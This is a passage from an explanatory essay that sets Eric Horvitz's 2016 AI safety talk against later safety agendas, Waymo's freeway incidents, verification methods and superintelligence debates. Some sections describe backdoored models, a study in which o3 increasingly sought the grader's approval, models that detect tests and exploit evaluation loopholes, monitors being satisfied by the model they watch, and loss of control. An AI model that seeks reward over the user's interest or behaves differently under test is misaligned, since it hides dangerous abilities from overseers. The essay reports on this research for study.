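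Such a list can't include outcomes nobody has thought of, and testing for rare failures takes a lot of data. The subcommittee put the death rate on American roads at about one per 100 million miles. At that rate, cars would have about a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need roughly that many death-free miles to be 95% confident that its self-driving cars were no worse than human drivers, and each major change to the software would weaken the evidence.

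The subcommittee looked to fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long managed risk and built documented arguments that their systems are safe. In Recommendation 19, it called on AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". AAAI had used almost the same phrase in its comments. The recommendation gave no agency a duty or a budget. Most commenters opposed broad regulation of AI, and the attendee reports that nobody on a panel in Pittsburgh would call for government regulation of AI designs.

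The council's Committee on Technology concluded that general AI, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. The letter introducing the report goes further and calls human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before 2036. Yet the report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave general AI at least an even chance by 2040. These estimates are hard to reconcile unless much of that chance falls between 2036 and 2040, though the subcommittee called the survey's predictions highly uncertain.

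The committee also concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not those fears were justified, namely reduce present risks and fund research on longer-term ones. That is reasonable for research but less so for preparation, since a government that expected a dangerous system would want early warning of it. The subcommittee did recommend that the government monitor milestones towards general AI and that companies report when they were close to reaching one. It acknowledged that competition might make companies more secretive and monitoring harder.

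MIRI nevertheless called the report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate over AI risk and recommended research on longer-term problems. President Obama also favoured watching for milestones. He told *Wired* that if general AI emerged over three or five decades, later generations would be able to see it coming and "figure it out".

The companion research plan, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), gives four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. The systems work in environments with too many possible states to test, they may keep learning after release, their programmed goals may not match the intended ones, and people respond to them in different ways. The plan lists "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" among the areas that need more investment. But it sets objectives for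 the government as a whole and leaves agencies to choose their own research, so it did not commit any agency to funding work in that area.

There is no proof that Horvitz's talk influenced either government document. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* does not mention him or the talk, although its footnotes cite the AAAI panel he commissioned and the hundred-year study he funded. The phrase "open world" recalls his work, but other researchers were using it by then, including some whom Dietterich cites. The research plan has a clearer link to the Pittsburgh meeting. Jason Matheny, who spoke at the meeting and directed the intelligence agencies' research arm, co-chaired the task force that wrote the plan, and Launchbury was a member. Their presence at the meeting doesn't show which talks influenced them, and the plan's account of the four difficulties does not name Horvitz.

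## How the talk compares with AI safety agendas from 2018 to 2026

### How the agendas changed

In 2018, safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Work on specification tries to make a system behave as its designer intends. Work on robustness tries to keep the system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and work on assurance tries to let its human operators analyse and understand it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses the same categories in an introductory brief.

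Every technical point in the available accounts of Horvitz's talk fits this scheme. Wireheading and the badly structured utility function that someone raised after the talk are failures of specification. Unknown unknowns and uncertain parameters come under robustness, and the verification and monitoring in his Senate testimony come under assurance.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) kept robustness and added monitoring, alignment and "external safety". Alignment means building models that represent and safely pursue hard-to-specify human values. External safety, later renamed systemic safety, means using machine learning to protect AI systems from outside dangers such as cyberattacks. Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had worked with Amodei on the 2016 list of five problems.

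"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) treats robustness much as Horvitz did. It discusses open worlds and unknown unknowns, and notes that even a stop sign has endless variants. A car should ignore one that is printed on a shirt, fixed to an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer. The paper's discussion of monitoring goes further than the accounts of Horvitz's talk. He had asked what a model leaves out, but by 2021 researchers also had to find out what it contained without their knowledge. Large models had begun to show abilities that nobody had designed, and an attacker could hide a "backdoor" in one, so that a face-recognition lock opened for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery.

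The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Almost everything the attendee recorded from Horvitz's talk falls under malfunctions, which include unreliable behaviour and loss of control.

Misuse grew in importance because AI systems became able to do a wider range of things. A model that summarises scientific papers might also help someone plan an attack, whereas a stolen pedestrian detector can only detect pedestrians. The attendee's account, *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, does not mention misuse in Horvitz's talk, though it records Tom Mitchell raising the deliberate use of AI for dangerous ends at the same meeting. Horvitz addressed the subject in his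 November 2016 testimony, when he warned senators about systems that could influence people's beliefs without their noticing.

Later agendas also pay more attention to how companies behave. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) cite Boeing, which made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats competitive races and organisational failures as separate categories of risk. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most such efforts remained voluntary. The available accounts of Horvitz's talk mention neither races between companies nor pressure to release a product early.

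### Unknown unknowns after ten years

Researchers have made uneven progress on Horvitz's first concern. In his 2024 survey, Dietterich pictures the open world as nested regions. The task is at the centre, surrounded by whatever the system's model can represent, then whatever its designers know about, and then an unlimited space of other possibilities. A program that has learned to tell cars from bicycles keeps only the features that separate them, so it may be unable to detect that a OneWheel, a motorised board with one wheel in the middle, is something new.

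He describes a test with pictures from 80 familiar categories and 20 new ones. A detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random new picture as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two standard methods, which look for pictures far from the training examples, scored 0.51 and 0.44. The best method, which checked how strongly the network favoured its top category, scored 0.72.

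Dietterich's explanation is that these networks respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of strange ones. An elephant with wings still has a trunk and tusks, so the network classifies it as an elephant. An ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree may trigger a false alarm. He blurred the objects in photographs to see which features mattered, and the results fitted this explanation.

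Models trained on very large datasets do better because they can represent most of what their designers know about, but they can still miss what the designers don't know about. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) states that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

Dietterich therefore also recommends searching for failures before release, as Horvitz and his co-authors did for mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. In one project he describes, a program altered the simulated movements of nearby vehicles to cause as much trouble as possible for a self-driving system, and collisions rose by 376%. After the researchers retrained the system on the difficult cases, it collided in 17.7% of them. Dietterich leaves open how much further rounds of this process would help.

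Some failures do not appear in a car's own records. Suppose a car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear. The car measures two metres and records a success. To recognise the near miss, it would have to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich suggests this problem as a topic for a doctoral thesis.

The organisers of the Pittsburgh meeting had used a highway construction zone as their example of a hard case. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Several cars had entered a closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said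 nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

Engineers had worried about construction zones for at least a decade, so these zones are not unknown unknowns in the strict sense. More likely, the software could not interpret a particular arrangement of cones, signs and parked patrol cars. Horvitz's distinction is often hard to apply because designers may know about a type of hazard and still miss most of the forms it takes.

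Waymo's cars nevertheless had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, by the company's own analysis, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The reduction was 841 crashes, which implies that the cars had about 185 over some 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the direction of that result. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers' 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco.

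Waymo's good average crash rate is compatible with its freeway failures because the rate counts all miles, and most miles are routine. When one human driver misreads a closure, the next may read it correctly, but a gap in Waymo's software is in every car that runs it. Horvitz's proposal to combine models has the same weakness when the models share a blind spot.

A regulator can therefore reasonably act on a few incidents even when the average is good. The ban also has a downside if passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway ride with a human driver instead. In 2014, Horvitz made a similar argument about slow adoption.

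### Systems that aim to please the grader

Besides wireheading, a system might learn what its grader rewards and aim for that, regardless of what the user wants. Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

Pleasing the grader and helping the user usually call for the same behavior, so it is hard to tell which one a model is trying to do. For example, a model that believes its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, may write them to earn reward or because it assumes the user likes them too. To separate these motives, the researchers trained each model further on invented documents that presented conflicting preferences as facts, with the grader wanting one thing and the user or developer another. They could then see from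 the model's choice whose approval it was seeking.

In the test, later versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one reinforcement learning run sided with the grader more than earlier versions did. The run included no safety training.

The comparison is informative because the versions came from the same run and differed mainly in how much training they had received. But the beliefs were artificial, and companies normally add safety training before releasing a model. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can push a model towards seeking reward, but it doesn't measure how often released models do so.

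If Horvitz's "reflective analysis" meant that a system checks its own plans, it would do little to correct a model that has learned to seek approval, because the model would check its plans against the grader's preferences and find nothing wrong. A separate monitor would be more likely to catch the problem, provided the model has not also learned what satisfies the monitor.

The same problem affects testing, for which Horvitz wanted companies to develop shared practices. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly beat emissions tests with software that detected the test and reduced pollution while it ran. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn such behaviour in training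 without anyone intending it. Neither the attendee's notes nor Horvitz's testimony mentions systems that behave differently during tests.

### Verification and failsafe design

Horvitz told senators that engineers could guarantee safe operation if their assumptions about the world held. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) builds a research programme on that idea. It proposes pairing an AI system with a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

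The proposal makes Horvitz's condition explicit but does not remove it. For example, the verifier can correctly prove that a route is safe in a world model that leaves out a closed bridge. Writing the statement of acceptable effects is also hard. "No collisions" is easy to state for a car, but nobody has a comparable formula for an assistant that answers questions about medicine, law and personal life.

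Dietterich suggests a more modest check on what a network has learned between its training examples. For two neighbouring examples *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a network *f*, he would find the largest value of

| *f*(α*x*₁ + (1 − α)*x*₂) − [α*f*(*x*₁) + (1 − α)*f*(*x*₂)] |

as α runs from 0 to 1. This measures how far the network strays from a straight line between its two answers. Suppose a network recommends a following distance of 20 metres at 40 kilometres per hour and 40 metres at 80. Halfway between, at 60, the straight line gives 30 metres. If the network says 5, the difference is 25 metres, and engineers should collect an example at that speed and retrain.

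The check is harder to apply to images, because the average of two photographs is usually not a picture of anything. Dietterich suggests comparing descriptions of situations instead, such as the positions and speeds of vehicles. He warns that existing methods for finding the largest difference may not work on large networks.

Engineers also need to estimate the risk that remains, which is hard because serious failures are rare. Dietterich describes simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correcting for the added frequency. For example, if a hazard appears on 1 trip in 10,000, engineers might include it in half of 2,000 simulated trips. If it causes 100 crashes, the simulated crash rate is 5%. The hazard was 5,000 times as common as in reality, so they divide that rate by 5,000 and estimate that the hazard causes 1 crash in 100,000 real trips.

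In his example of a system that finds runways, 57.2% of the samples from a targeted search of this kind fell in regions where the system failed, compared with 0.6% for ordinary random sampling. The final estimate is only as accurate as the figure for how often each hazard occurs, and it leaves out any hazard missing from the simulation.

Horvitz borrowed the idea of failsafe design from engineering, where somebody usually keeps control of the machine. Such design has become harder where companies publish a model's "weights", the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then run a copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that the company cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. They also note that agents, systems that act with little supervision, leave people less time to intervene before a failure does harm. This is another form of the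 handover problem, since an agent may take hundreds of actions while nobody is watching.

### Safety beyond the machine

Some critics think that AI safety research shouldn't start from a list of technical problems. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems. He argues that no choice of model or algorithm is enough to make an AI system safe, and that designers also have to analyse how people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which makes a related complaint about the 2016 list.

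Suppose a hospital installs a program that predicts dangerous infections. It combines several models, reports its uncertainty accurately and raises an alarm in time. If the hospital has cut its night staff and one nurse is answering alarms from forty beds, the patient may still die, and improving the program's predictions would not prevent it.

The criticism fits the attendee's notes on Horvitz's talk fairly well, since stacked models, sensitivity analysis and reflective analysis are all changes to the machine. But those notes are selective, and the criticism fits Horvitz's wider work less well. In 2015 he and Dietterich wrote about pilots taking over from autopilots, and his testimony covers people's attention during handovers, the conduct of trials and the reporting of results.

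Horvitz said less about why an organisation with good procedures might stop following them. Dietterich addressed this in 2025, also drawing on Leveson. He treats safety as a control problem in which the "controller" includes the companies that build and run a system, government regulators and elected officials. They must correct for disturbances such as budget cuts and staff reductions, because systems tend to drift towards the edge of what is safe. He recommends studying organisations with good safety records in dangerous work. These organisations treat every near miss as a sign that something is wrong and, in a crisis, give authority to whoever can solve the problem, regardless of rank.

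Dietterich reached this position while continuing his work on detecting novelty, and the two depend on each other. A regulator cannot respond to a near miss that no sensor or person has noticed. Waymo's software failed to recognise the closures on California's freeways, and a state agency supplied the correction.

### Superintelligence and Horvitz's later views

In 2016 Horvitz had to persuade an amused audience that superintelligence deserved a response. Official assessments have since taken up the subject. The governments that attended the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Bengio and colleagues, who wrote the report, define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February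 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. They used evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement does not cover models released since.

Amodei's public position has changed too. In Pittsburgh he thought it was too early to work on superintelligence directly. In 2023, as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

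Some informed researchers are still sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work, and they think people can keep control by fairly ordinary means. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than base policy on a hypothetical superintelligence. Both contributed to the 2026 report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a member of the writing group.

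Rapid gains in what AI can do don't refute this view, since it rests on the gap between AI gaining an ability and people using it in important decisions. The 700 million weekly users that Bengio and colleagues count don't refute it either, because asking a chatbot for a recipe gives the chatbot no power. The argument is weaker for harms that don't require wide adoption. For example, a single system that can find and exploit flaws in software could do damage long before most companies have reorganised around AI.

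Horvitz later became more specific about catastrophe. In April 2024, he and three other leaders of the hundred-year study published ten recommendations in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). They reject the choice between short-term and long-term concerns and call both critically important. Their tenth recommendation is to investigate potential catastrophes scientifically, such as the use of AI to design fast-spreading pathogens and "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". They also recommend failsafe designs, simulations and "red teaming", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

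This list does not include the scepticism found in the 2009 panel and the 2015 article. Horvitz and colleagues do not repeat the argument that computational complexity makes an intelligence explosion unlikely, and they do not say how likely a loss of control is. Four people signed the document, so it may not match Horvitz's own view in every detail.

His position on regulation moved further. In 2016 he told senators that formal industry standards might make sense, as long as they did not impede innovation. The 2024 recommendations call for laws to prevent the deployment of powerful AI systems that fail to meet due diligence standards. In 2026 The Stanford Daily reported that he was calling for AI governance and foresaw changes to human existence.
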